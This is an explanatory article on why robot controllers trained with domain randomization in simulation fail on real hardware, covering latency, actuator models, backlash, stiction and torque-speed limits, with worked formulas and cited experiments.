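# When real robots leave the range their simulators trained them for

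## What does training on randomized simulations promise, and when is a real robot outside the range?

Domain randomization trains robot controllers in simulation. The training program generates many simulated robots, each with somewhat different masses, friction, motor strength, timing or camera images, and searches for a single controller that works on all of them. Engineers hope that the real robot will behave like one more of these variations, and often it does. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) reports that in legged locomotion, controllers trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on hardware with no further training, while robots that handle objects typically still need some real data. Failures occur when the real robot has a delay, a motor limit, a kind of contact, a worn part or a sensor fault that none of the simulated robots had.

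A simulator is a program that computes how a robot and its surroundings move. It calculates the forces from the current positions, velocities and motor commands, advances the scene by a few thousandths of a second, and repeats. Its equations contain numbers that an engineer can set, such as the mass of a forearm or the friction of a floor. The equations also omit some physical effects, such as the bending of an arm's links, which most robot simulators treat as perfectly rigid.

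The controller is a policy, a program (usually a neural network) that turns sensor readings into commands for the robot, typically tens of times a second. Reinforcement learning produces the policy by trial and error: the training program runs the policy, scores the result with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network to make higher-scoring behavior more likely. This takes millions of attempts, many of them clumsy, so engineers prefer to run them in simulation. However, the policy can then learn behavior that works only because of an error in the simulator.

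### Training for an average over many simulators

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) contains the best-known statement of the idea, that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation". In the paper's experiment, a network trained only on crude rendered images with random textures and lighting located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 cm. Varying the textures does not add the physical effects that the paper lists as missing from simulators of the time, including gear backlash (free play between gear teeth), wear and bending parts.

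Jakobi proposed a bolder version of the claim twenty years earlier, in 1997. According to Muratore, Ramos and colleagues in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Jakobi argued that a simulation's inaccuracy or incompleteness does not matter as long as the controller succeeds reliably within it. Jakobi's group added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Later researchers mostly vary the simulator's own settings, which is called dynamics randomization when those settings concern physics, motors and timing.

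Muratore and colleagues write the goal of training as the maximization of

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau \mid \theta,\, \xi)}\left[\;\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the policy, and $\xi$ for a complete list of simulator settings, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays. The distribution $p(\xi)$ gives the probability of drawing each list. For most settings, it consists of an interval, called the randomization range, and a rule for picking a value from it. A trajectory $\tau$ is one run of the policy in the simulator with settings $\xi$. It consists of the states $s_t$ (where everything is and how fast it moves) and the actions $a_t$ (the policy's commands) at steps $t = 0$ to $T-1$. The function $r$ is the reward for a single step. The discount factor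 $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The inner $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the chance events in a single simulated world, and the outer $\mathbb{E}$ averages over worlds.

This formula does not include the real robot. An engineer chooses $p(\xi)$, and training makes the policy good on the simulations it covers. Because the formula measures average rather than worst-case performance, a policy can score well and still fail in parts of the range that training rarely samples.

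### A puck, an arm and 95 settings

*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) is one of the standard demonstrations of the method. A Fetch robot arm with seven joints had to push a puck across a table to a random target. At each step, the policy received a reward of 0 if the puck was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. It trained entirely in simulation, with 95 randomized settings of the following kinds.

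| What varied | Range during training | When a new value was drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each arm link | 0.25 to 4 times the default | each episode |
| Damping of each joint | 0.2 to 20 times the default | each episode |
| Mass of the puck | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | each episode |
| Friction of the puck | 0.1 to 5 | each episode |
| Damping of the puck | 0.01 to 0.2 N·s/m | each episode |
| Height of the table | 0.73 to 0.77 m | each episode |
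| Gains of the joint controller | 0.5 to 2 times the default | each episode |
| Time between actions | 40 ms plus a random extra | each step |
| Sensor noise | 5% of each reading's usual spread | each step |

An episode is one attempt at the task, here about four seconds long. Masses and friction usually stay fixed throughout an episode, though Muratore and colleagues say this practice has no rigorous theoretical justification.

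Peng and colleagues had no separate setting for latency, the time between a command being sent and its effect being reported back to the policy. They imitated it by holding each action for an irregular time before asking the policy for the next one. The extra time followed an exponential distribution whose mean, fixed within an episode, lay between 1 and 8 ms. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, explains that many simulators advance only once the policy has returned an action, so the action takes effect in exactly the situation the policy has just measured. A physical robot keeps moving while its computer works, so each command is based on a measurement that is already out of date. Holding actions for irregular times imitates latency only roughly, because it varies how often the policy acts without making its measurements out of date.

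The policy still transferred to the real robot with no further training, which is called zero-shot transfer. It succeeded in 91% of simulated attempts and 89% of 28 real ones. The policy was a network with an internal memory, which let it infer how the arm and puck were responding. A network trained without randomization failed in all ten real attempts, but it also lacked the memory. A better comparison is with a network that had no memory but trained on randomized dynamics, which succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts. Randomization therefore seems to account for most of the improvement and memory for some of the rest, though the samples are small.

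Peng and colleagues also trained policies with one source of variation removed from each. On the real arm, success fell to 29% when the time between actions was constant in training and to 25% without sensor noise. Fixing the friction of the puck gave 48%, and fixing the link masses gave 64%. They took this as a sign that coping with latency and noise matters for transfer. The inference is reasonable but goes further than the results, which show that irregular timing in training helped on this robot, but not that the irregularity resembled the robot's actual delays.

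In another test, the researchers attached a bag of chips to the bottom of the puck. The bag slid more easily than the bare puck and its contents shifted, which no setting for a rigid puck can reproduce. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts, so a robot can be outside the simulated range in some respect and still do its job.

### The reality gap and the performance gap

That result is easier to describe with two terms that people often run together. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey that first circulated in 2025, reserve "reality gap" for the difference between the simulated and the real robot and surroundings. Its main parts concern motion and sensing. For motion they define

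$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{M}_r}\Big[\,D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\;\|\;T_{\text{real}}(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big],$$

where $T_{\text{sim}}$ and $T_{\text{real}}$ give the probabilities of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, in simulation and in reality, and $D$ is some measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The average runs over states and actions that occur in the real environment, $\mathcal{M}_r$. The sensing part has the same form and compares what the simulated and the real sensors report in the same state.

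The performance gap belongs to one particular policy $\pi$. It is the difference between how well that policy does in the two places,

$$G_{\text{perf}} = \left|\,J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)\,\right|,$$

with $J$ again the expected total reward.

A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap, because $D$ includes every difference in motion while $J$ reflects only those that change the reward. A policy can also use feedback to correct errors. If a joint moves less than expected, the policy can detect the shortfall in the next reading and make it up with the next command. In the pushing experiment, Peng and colleagues sent the same target motion to the simulated and real arms, and the joints followed visibly different paths, by amounts that varied from joint to joint. Yet the policy's success rates in simulation and on the real arm differed by two percentage points.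 (The simulated rate is an average over randomized worlds, so this does not compare the real arm with the simulation that best matches it.) Aljalbout and colleagues conclude that replicating reality exactly is neither achievable nor necessary, as long as the policy is robust to the remaining differences.

A robot can also fail when its average discrepancy from the simulator is small. For example, a discrepancy confined to the few milliseconds in which a foot lands adds little to the average over a whole walk, but it can still tip the robot over. A small performance gap also doesn't mean that a policy is good, since a policy that never moves the puck does equally badly in simulation and on the real robot.

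### Three ways of being outside the range

Whether the real robot counts as one more variation depends on what the simulated variations had in common. It can fall outside their range in three ways, each of which requires a different fix.

**A real value can fall outside its training interval** even when the simulator has a setting for it. In Peng's experiment, the real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, within the interval of 0.1 to 0.4 kg, and a 1 kg puck would have been outside it. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) describes what is probably a case on a real robot. A legged robot whose policy had trained with what the paper calls nominal randomization sagged and stepped irregularly under an added 15 kg, failing all five trials. It also failed every trial on an oiled plastic sheet. Mass and friction are ordinary simulator settings, so if the nominal intervals excluded such a heavy load and such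 a slippery floor, wider intervals could in principle have included both.

**An unsampled combination or change.** A robot can be outside the range even when every value lies inside its interval, because training never included those values together or never included the way they change. Training misses some combinations because there are too many to cover. Peng's training used about 100 million steps, or roughly a million episodes. If an engineer draws settings independently, the chance that six particular ones all land in the top tenth of their distributions is one in a million, so the whole of training would contain about one such episode. For ten settings, it would almost certainly contain none. A robot that is heavy, stiff, slippery and weak at once may therefore be new to the policy even though no single measurement looks unusual.

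Training can omit changes that a real robot meets because of the schedule on which the simulator draws new values. Suppose an arm trained on Peng's scheme is halfway through a push when someone hangs a weight on it. The masses before and after may both have been common in training, but no training episode contained the jump, and a policy that infers the load from the first moments of an episode has had no practice in revising that inference. The Shanghai team therefore advises drawing new values on the timescale at which the real quantity varies, and including events such as a payload added mid-task. Motor response falls between the two usual schedules, because it drifts slowly with heat and wear rather than staying constant or changing at every step.

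Hardware evidence for this category is harder to interpret. In *HORIZON* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot with a policy trained on near-nominal randomization barely kept its balance with a 3 kg iron ball attached to its body, and did worse with a heavier ball or with two balls. Two balls could be a combination that training lacked, but they also weigh more than one, so the total may have exceeded the range of masses used in training.

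**A missing effect.** Something happens on the real robot that no setting of the training simulator can produce. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, make this precise. Start from a simulator with default settings. Changing the settings to $\xi$ alters the motion in the same way as leaving them alone and adding an extra torque $\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;\xi)$ at the joints, where the torque depends on the state $s$. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the collection of all such torque functions that the simulator's available settings can generate. The difference between the default simulator and the real robot corresponds to some torque function too, and randomization can include the real robot only if

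$$\tau_{\text{reality gap}} \in \mathcal{F}.$$

This condition still holds when a value lies outside its interval, because the right function is in $\mathcal{F}$ and training drew from too small a part of it. When an effect is missing, the function is not in $\mathcal{F}$, and widening the intervals does not add it. Cha and colleagues give two reasons why it may be absent. Users may be unable to vary the relevant quantity in the training software, as often happens with the softness of contacts. Or the simulator's formula may be too simple, as with motor models that ignore how a gear's resistance depends on its earlier movement. The Shanghai team gives the example of cable twisting, which no choice of values can reproduce if the model omits it.

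Cha and colleagues trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg, in simulations that randomized floor friction, link masses (40% either way), joint damping, motor strength, sensor noise, pushes and delays of up to 10 ms. On the real robot, these policies walked across an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, but they all fell on a gym mat 6 cm thick. Friction settings change how easily a foot slides, but none of the randomized settings makes the ground sink under it. Policies trained by a different method crossed the same mat, so the robot was physically able to cross it.

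The mat test does not isolate softness, since a mat also has an uneven surface. The cause is clearer in a companion simulation test, because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed. They added springs to the joints, which training had never included, and commanded a walk at 0.8 m/s. The randomized policies had averaged 0.42 m/s under default conditions and 0.17 m/s with joint damping and friction at the top of their trained ranges. With the springs, two of the three policies collapsed and the third did not move forward. These policies were already slow without the springs, so the comparison probably overstates how much the springs would harm a better walker.

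Whether an effect is missing depends on the simulator used for training. The simulator in which Cha and colleagues ran their tests had an adjustable contact softness, which they used to imitate yielding ground. An engineer who thinks of this effect, and whose training simulator has such a setting, can vary it over a range like any other parameter.

A single trial can also be inside the training range in one respect and outside it in another. In *HLO-AMP* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid carried boxes of 7 to 8 kg, at the edge of the masses used in training but not beyond them. The motors tolerated brief overloads, but sustained work at that weight led to thermal shutdown. If the simulated motors never heat up, the shutdown is due to an effect missing from the simulation, regardless of the box's weight.

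### No guarantee of being inside

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes the purpose of domain randomization as training on a distribution broad enough to include the real world. But Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) state in *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* that there is no guarantee that the real system lies within the randomized ranges, or that they cover it well. According to Lee, randomization helps when the real system falls within or near the variations represented in training. Methods that widen the ranges automatically do so only for settings an engineer has listed, and theorems about the reliability of domain randomization commonly assume that the real robot is one of the simulated ones.

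Even a range that contains the true value may be of little use. The Shanghai team points out that the distribution can place almost no probability near that value, so the policy gets little training there, and that very broad ranges produce cautious policies without necessarily fixing the failures seen on hardware. An engineer can weigh a payload or time a delay and compare the result with the interval used in training. But if the simulator leaves out an effect, there is no interval to compare with, and the first sign of the omission may be that the robot falls even though every listed setting is within its range.

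## What goes wrong when real motors respond later or differently than simulated ones?

Simulators often leave out part of what happens between a policy's command and the movement of a joint. In the simplest ones, the joint produces the requested torque instantly. On a real robot, the command first travels through a computer, a data link and a motor driver. Current then builds up in the motor, and the gears take up their slack before the joint moves. Engineers call the motor, together with its gears, electronics and low-level software, an actuator. *Sim-to-Real* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) identified inaccurate actuator models and missing latency as two major causes of the reality gap on a four-legged robot. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe related problems on much newer robots.

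### How a few milliseconds make a joint shake

Policies for legged robots usually send each joint a target angle, 50 to 200 times a second, and leave the torque to a faster loop called a PD controller. It computes

$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*} - q) - k_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q$ is the joint's angle, $\dot q$ its speed and $q^{*}$ the target. The first term pulls the joint toward the target like a spring of stiffness $k_p$. The second resists motion like a damper of strength $k_d$.

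Suppose that the measurements reach this controller $T$ seconds late. As the joint swings toward its target, an up-to-date spring would stop pushing at the moment of arrival. The delayed one pushes for another $T$ seconds, because it is still working from an angle measured before the joint arrived. This adds a little energy on every swing, while the damper takes some away. For short delays the old angle is roughly $q - T\dot q$. Putting that into the formula, with the target at zero, gives

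$$\tau \approx -k_p\,q - (k_d - k_p T)\,\dot q.$$

The delay has subtracted $k_p T$ from the damping. Once $T$ exceeds about $k_d/k_p$, the damping is negative and the swings grow.

Control engineers get a more exact limit by following a small oscillation once around the loop, from the measured angle through the controller and the joint and back to the measured angle. Take a joint with inertia $J = 0.1$ kg m², $k_p = 40$ N·m/rad, $k_d = 0.5$ N·m·s/rad and no friction. At frequency $\omega$, one trip around the loop multiplies the size of the oscillation by

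$$|L(\omega)| = \frac{\sqrt{k_p^2 + k_d^2\,\omega^2}}{J\,\omega^2}.$$

Slow oscillations come back larger and fast ones smaller. Oscillations at the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ come back the same size. Setting the expression equal to 1 gives $0.01\,\omega_c^4 = 1600 + 0.25\,\omega_c^2$, so $\omega_c \approx 20.3$ rad/s, or about 3.2 swings a second.

An oscillation that returns at the same size and exactly in step with itself never dies out. This joint would behave that way if it had no damping. The damping term makes the returning oscillation arrive early, by an angle called the phase margin:

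$$\varphi = \arctan\!\left(\frac{k_d\,\omega_c}{k_p}\right) \approx 0.249 \text{ rad},$$

which is about 14 degrees of a 360-degree cycle. A delay of $T$ makes the oscillation arrive later by $\omega_c T$. It uses up the whole phase margin when

$$T_{\max} = \frac{\varphi}{\omega_c} = \frac{0.249}{20.3} \approx 0.012 \text{ s}.$$

This is the delay margin, and it is close to the 12.5 ms that the rough rule $k_d/k_p$ gives. If the engineer makes the spring four times as stiff by raising $k_p$ to 160 and changes nothing else, the crossover frequency rises to 40.2 rad/s, the phase margin falls to 0.125 rad, and the delay margin falls to about 3 ms, a quarter of its earlier value.

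With the softer spring, the exact equation of motion gives the following behavior after a small knock.

| Delay | Size of each swing compared with the one before |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | 55% smaller |
| 5 ms | 38% smaller |
| 10 ms | 14% smaller |
| 15 ms | 20% larger |

If a policy is trained on this joint with delays drawn between 0 and 10 ms, but the real delay is 15 ms, the joint settles in every simulated episode, and longer training won't reveal the instability. The only hint is that swings last longer near the top of the range. An engineer could spot the problem by plotting that trend, but training only averages it into the reward. On the robot, a one-degree tremor would grow past two degrees after four swings, in a little over a second. Friction in a real joint would add some damping and raise the delay limit, and the motor's maximum torque would eventually stop the growth, though a walking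 robot may well have fallen by then.

Training may push a policy close to instability. A stiffer response corrects errors faster, and the reward won't discourage it if it stays stable at every delay in the training range.

Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a range of this width in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, drawing a delay of 0 to 10 ms at each reset of the simulation for a Unitree G1 humanoid. Their policies then reproduced motions such as dances, runs and jumps on the real robot. The policies evidently tolerated the robot's actual delay, but their success does not show how much more they could have tolerated. Yi and colleagues delayed the commands on their way to the joint controllers, which adds delay to the loop that runs through the policy. The same reasoning applies to that loop, but its stiffness and damping depend on how strongly the network has learned to react,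 so an engineer cannot simply look them up and calculate a delay margin.

### Measured delays on Minitaur

Tan and colleagues measured the delays in their robot, Minitaur. Made by Ghost Robotics, it is about half a meter long and has eight motors that drive its legs without gears. The researchers sent a motor a pulse lasting a single time step and timed how long the robot took to report the resulting twitch. The delay was 3 ms for the small onboard processor that ran the PD controllers and typically 15 to 19 ms for the separate computer that ran the policy.

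Their simulator, Bullet, had neither delay. It also set each motor's effort so that the combined error in angle and speed would be zero at the end of the coming time step, whereas a real PD controller can use only the angle and speed it has already measured, which are slightly out of date. Bullet's motors could therefore stay stable at a stiffness that made the real ones oscillate.

The researchers first replaced Bullet's motor with the textbook equations for an ideal electric motor,

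$$I = \frac{V - K_t\,\dot q}{R}, \qquad \tau = K_t\,I,$$

where $V$ is the applied voltage, $R$ the resistance of the windings, $I$ the current and $K_t$ a constant of the motor. (The term $K_t\dot q$ makes the available torque fall as the motor speeds up.) With this model, controllers that worked in simulation often left the real Minitaur sinking to the floor or unable to lift its feet. Tan and colleagues explained that torque is proportional to current only in an ideal motor. In a real one, it levels off as the current rises, so the equations overstated the torque just when the legs needed most of it. They replaced the straight line with a bent one. A simulated motor then closely matched a real motor following a sine wave. The diagnosis is convincing but somewhat indirect, because it relies on the known behavior of motors and on that test, with no torque recordings from the robot as it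 sank.

To add latency, they timestamped the simulated sensor readings and gave the policy an earlier reading that matched the delay. They also randomized this delay between 0 and 40 ms, a range that comfortably includes the measured values. With the original simulator, training had produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately. With the improved simulator, training produced a gallop that reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the real robot.

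### Why random pushes did not help

The improved simulator alone does not show that the motor and delay models were necessary, since general toughness might have served as well. Tan and colleagues tested this on a trotting gait, under three training conditions:

- the original simulator, with neither the new motor model nor latency;
- the original simulator, with random pushes to the robot's body during training;
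- the improved simulator, with the same pushes.

The researchers trained 100 controllers for each condition, using different random seeds and training settings. They picked the three with the highest simulated returns (total rewards) and ran each three times on the real robot. All the selected controllers did well in simulation. On the robot, those trained in the original simulator performed poorly, whether or not they had trained with pushes, while those trained in the improved simulator did about as well as they had in simulation. The researchers also report that controllers did not work on the robot if the simulator lacked either the motor model or the latency.

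The pushes were strong, applying 130 to 220 N to the simulated robot's body in a random direction for 0.06 seconds about every 1.2 seconds. But they had little in common with the effect of a delay. As the approximate formula above shows, a delay acts like an extra torque at each joint in the direction the joint is already moving. The pushes did not depend on how the joints were moving, so a policy can learn to recover from them without training on delays that amplify a joint's oscillation. It may also learn quick, forceful corrections, which make a delayed control loop less stable.

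Nine runs per condition is a small sample, although the runs came from a pool of 300 trained controllers and the difference was large. Choosing the controllers that scored best in simulation may also have widened the difference, because errors in the original simulator may have inflated the scores of its top three.

Randomization also helped, but it did not replace modeling the delay and the torque limit. In the simulator that included both, controllers trained with varied physics or pushes transferred better than those trained without. The best group, which also used only four sensor readings, trotted more than three meters and kept its balance in all nine runs.

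### When nobody can write down the motor's equations

Minitaur's gearless motors are unusually easy to describe with equations. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich that weighs about 32 kg, has 12 more complicated actuators. In each, a motor turns a gearbox that winds a spring, and the spring's deflection produces the torque at the joint. Three control loops, one feeding the next, turn the target angle into a voltage. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies with three models of this actuator, keeping the rest of the training the same.

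When policies trained in simulation with either of two actuator models ran on the real robot, its legs shook violently and it could not take a single step without falling. The first was an ideal model that delivered any requested torque immediately. The second was built by hand and ran the real actuator's control code with measured and calculated physical constants. The researchers spent more than a week adjusting its latency, damping and friction to match recorded torques.

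The third model was a small neural network trained on data from the robot. It predicted a joint's torque from the joint's speed and its distance from the target angle, both taken at the present moment and 10 and 20 ms earlier. Because these inputs reached back further than the actuator's delays, the network could reproduce a late response without anyone specifying the delay. The training data took less than four minutes to collect. ANYmal moved its feet in waves of 1 to 25 cycles a second while people disturbed it by hand, and the 12 joints together yielded more than a million samples. On data not used in training, the network's average torque error was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for the ideal model.

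The policy trained with this network walked for five minutes under changing commands without a failure. On the real robot, its average speed was within 2.2% of the command, only slightly worse than in simulation. A separate policy trained for speed ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record.

Only the actuator model differed, so the comparison is strong evidence that the actuator model caused the falls. It is much weaker evidence about which part of the actuator was responsible. Hwangbo and colleagues write that the shaking was "probably" due to delays that the models handled badly. Results with the learned network don't show whether they are right, because the network reproduces delay, friction, the spring and the control loops together.

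Delay is still a plausible cause. The joint controllers used $k_p = 50$ and $k_d = 0.1$, which by the rough rule $k_d/k_p$ would give a frictionless joint a delay margin of only 2 ms. ANYmal's joints do have friction, and the policy's own corrections change the result, so this figure indicates sensitivity to delay rather than an actual limit. Hwangbo and colleagues also explain that the hand-built model was hard to adjust because such an actuator's response time depends on the size of the movement. A single latency value that suits small movements is therefore wrong for large ones, and randomizing it between episodes would not make it vary within a stride.

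The conclusion also depends on what else the training varied. The policies trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with link masses up to 15% higher or lower and centers of mass and joint positions shifted by up to 2 cm. The researchers also added noise to the measured joint speeds and the body's velocity, but they describe no randomization of motor strength or delay. Varied masses, varied geometry and noisy velocities therefore did not make up for a bad actuator model. Nobody trained a policy on an ideal motor with widely randomized delay and strength, so we don't know whether it would also have failed.

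The successful policies also did not need an exact match between the simulator and the robot. They kept working for more than three months while the researchers modified the robot. The changes included about 2 kg of different equipment and one drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original.

### A hydraulic robot that fell behind its commands

The case for using learned actuator models for complicated motors, which seemed strong after ANYmal's result, is less clear for a robot roughly ten times as heavy. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a four-legged robot that weighs more than 300 kg and is moved by 24 hydraulic cylinders sharing one pump. When one cylinder draws fluid, the pressure available to the others changes, and the fluid itself compresses. As a result, torque starts to change early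 but takes time to reach the requested value, which makes this a slow response more than a pure delay.

Lee and colleagues' first policy commanded torques directly and was trained in a simulator that assumed the joints would deliver them. On the real robot, the policy worked at 0.4 m/s, but at higher commanded speeds the robot lost its balance and tipped forward. They found the cause by recording the requested and actual torques, which showed that the actual torque failed to keep up. Walking slowly requires only slow changes in torque, which the hydraulics could follow, so a cautious first test would have missed the problem.

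The remedy was a formula that predicts the torque one time step ahead. In simplified notation,

$$\tau_{\text{next}} = a\,(q^{*} - q) + b\,\tau - c\,\dot q + \text{impact correction},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants fitted to recordings from the robot. The term $b\,\tau$ carries part of the present torque into the next step, which makes the simulated joint respond gradually. The impact correction applies when an outside force drives the joint against its own torque, as in a hard landing or a fall.

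Lee and colleagues fitted the formula and three kinds of neural network to the same 20 seconds of walking by a policy that had trained without any actuator model. In later walks at 0.4 and 1.0 m/s, the formula's typical torque error was 7 to 11 N·m, while the networks' errors ranged from 27 to 58 N·m. A walking policy trained in a simulator that used one of the networks did not learn a stable gait. Training with the formula produced a stable gait, and the real robot walked smoothly at 1 m/s.

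This is consistent with the ANYmal result, because the training data were so different. ANYmal's network learned from minutes of deliberately varied and disturbed motion, while the hydraulic robot's networks learned from 20 seconds of ordinary walking. A policy falls constantly during training, and the falls involved impacts that were rare or absent in the hydraulic robot's data. A learned actuator model thus has its own limited range. Even ANYmal's network was less accurate on the finished policies' movements, with its error rising from 0.74 to 0.97 N·m.

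The walking comparison isolates the effect of the actuator model less well than the torque recordings do, because the successful policy both used the model and commanded joint angles, while the first did neither. Another policy commanded joint angles but trained with a stiff PD controller instead of the model. It also followed commands up to 1 m/s, but it jolted the body and did not lift the feet high enough to clear obstacles reliably. Changing the type of command therefore seems to account for much of the gain in speed, and the actuator model for the smoother and safer gait. The tests were walks of about 30 meters on a flat indoor floor, and the paper describes the policies' performance but does not give the number of falls.

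### Loose linkages and sticking joints in humanoids

Even an accurate motor model can miss what happens between the motor and the foot. Humanoid designers often place motors higher up the leg to keep the lower leg light, and connect them to the knee and ankle with rods, belts or cables. These linkages add joints that no motor drives directly, and each can be loose or stiff.

Looseness causes backlash, in which the motor moves a short distance before the joint follows. Backlash resembles a delay whose length depends on the motor's speed. A motor turning at 5 rad/s crosses one degree of free play in a linkage in about 3.5 ms, while one turning at 0.5 rad/s takes about 35 ms. The gap matters only when the force reverses direction, and the joint receives almost no torque while the motor crosses it. A randomized latency setting therefore cannot reproduce backlash, because it delays every command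 by a similar amount and then applies the command in full.

Tanaka, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation*, added this effect to simulations of BRUCE, a child-sized humanoid. Their simulator holds linked parts together with virtual springs and dampers. They made these very weak while the parts were within a small distance of proper alignment and progressively stronger beyond it, so the simulated linkage moved almost freely across the gap and then engaged.

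Policies trained without this looseness tended to fail when the real robot tipped backward. BRUCE has short heels, and the looseness in its linkages limits how hard a heel can press against the floor, so a policy that relies on the heel to stop a backward fall gets less force than it did in simulation. Policies trained with the looseness stepped earlier.

The explanation makes mechanical sense, but the evidence for it is qualitative. Tanaka and colleagues give no number of trials or falls for this comparison and no measurement of the free play in the legs. They also added backlash and a more general springiness together, so their results cannot separate the two effects. They leave a controlled comparison with simpler leg models to future work. Backlash is thus a suspected cause, supported by the change in behavior when they included it. Their training already varied mass by up to 20% in either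 direction, joint stiffness, and command delay up to 40 ms. If the policies without backlash were trained under the same settings, varying the delay did not prevent the problem.

Joints can also stick, because static friction (stiction) keeps a stationary joint from moving until the applied torque overcomes it. If the joint in the earlier calculation had 2 N·m of static friction, a PD controller with $k_p = 40$ would not move it until the target was 0.05 rad, or almost three degrees, away from the actual angle. The joint would then break free and might overshoot. This is especially troublesome in an ankle, because a standing robot balances with many small ankle corrections. A policy trained without static friction learned to balance in a simulator where each of those corrections had some effect.

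In *HuMBLE*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) randomized joint friction when training a walking policy for the Boston Dynamics Atlas R1 because the robot's ankle linkage has high static friction. The paper reports neither a measured friction value nor a fall caused by the friction. Engineers working with a current humanoid therefore considered the effect important enough to include in training, but the paper does not show what would have happened without the randomization.

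When Zhang and colleagues first ran the finished policy on their smaller robot, a Unitree G1, it held the ankles too stiffly. This had caused no difficulty in simulation, where the ground was flat, but the real robot stumbled frequently because its ankles did not yield when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The problem came from training, which had never penalized stiff ankles, and not from the motors, which may have followed the policy's commands exactly.

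Zhang and colleagues responded by training the policy on rough ground, with random heights at points 10 cm apart, which exposed it to a much wider range of ankle angles and impacts. They do not report how often the robot stumbled before or after the change. They observed the stumbling directly, but the link to ankle stiffness is their interpretation, and they publish no ankle measurements. Stiffer joints also tolerate less delay, so delay could have contributed, although the researchers do not mention it. Training on rough ground would probably help in either case, because it favors softer ankles.

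## What goes wrong when hardware runs out of power, heats up or wears?

A motor can respond on time and still fail to deliver the torque that a policy commands. The torque it can deliver depends on its speed, the battery's voltage and the temperature of its windings. It may also deliver the torque once and break a gear on the next attempt. Simulators commonly reduce these limits to one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. That is often enough for a short, gentle walk, but not for a flip, a sprint or half an hour of carrying a load.

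### Less torque at higher speed

A spinning motor also works as a generator. As it turns, it produces a voltage that opposes the supply, which engineers call back-EMF (for electromotive force). The faster the motor spins, the less voltage remains to push current through the windings, and the current is what produces torque. In the symbols of the ideal-motor equations that Tan and colleagues used for Minitaur, the largest torque at speed $\dot q$ is

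$$\tau_{\max}(\dot q) = \min\left(\tau_{\text{current}},\; \frac{K_t\,(V_{\max} - K_t\,\dot q)}{R}\right),$$

where $\tau_{\text{current}}$ is the torque at the highest current the motor driver allows. At low speeds the current limit applies, so the boundary is flat. Above a certain speed the voltage runs short, and the available torque falls along a straight line to zero.

A simulator with fixed bounds replaces this sloping boundary with a rectangle. The difference can be large. For the knee of the Unitree G1 humanoid, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, used a limit of 111 N·m up to 14.5 rad/s, falling to zero at 22.7 rad/s. At 20 rad/s, the knee can therefore produce only

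$$111 \times \frac{22.7 - 20}{22.7 - 14.5} \approx 37 \text{ N·m},$$

and by their friction formula the joint loses another 7 N·m before any torque reaches the leg. A rectangle with the same maximum would allow the full 111 N·m. Reinforcement learning tends to find and use this impossible corner, because a jump gets much of its energy from the end of the push, when the joints move fastest.

In *Learning Impact-Rich Rotational Maneuvers via Centroidal Velocity Rewards and Sim-to-Real Techniques*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by training a one-legged robot to do a front flip. The robot weighs 12.45 kg and consists of a thigh, a calf and a foot, with no arms to help it turn. It pushes off by extending its leg, then folds its knee in midair to bring its mass closer to its center, which raised the rotation speed from 7.4 to 10.6 rad/s in simulation. Extending the leg and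 folding the knee both require torque while the joints are moving fast.

The researchers trained one policy with the sloping limit and another with fixed bounds. The policy trained with fixed bounds completed the flip in its own simulator. In a simulator with the sloping limit, the motors delivered less torque than that policy commanded, both at takeoff and while the knee folded, and the robot landed before it had turned all the way over. The policy trained with the sloping limit completed the flip on the real robot. Kang and colleagues describe this as the first front flip by a one-legged hopper.

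The fixed-bounds policy ran only in simulation, so the comparison between the two policies shows what the sloping limit does to a policy that never trained with it, but not how the real robot would have failed. The flip on the real robot supports the motor model indirectly, because the measured torques followed the commanded ones.

A rectangle can also lie entirely within the motor's real limits. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured the torque-speed curves of the Booster T1 humanoid's motors and placed the corner of each rectangle at the bend in the curve. For the knee motor, this was 60 N·m at 12.57 rad/s. These limits keep the policy from learning impossible commands, but also prevent it from learning to use the higher speeds that the motor could reach with less torque. Even with this restriction, the T1 ran at up to 2 m/s in hardware trials.

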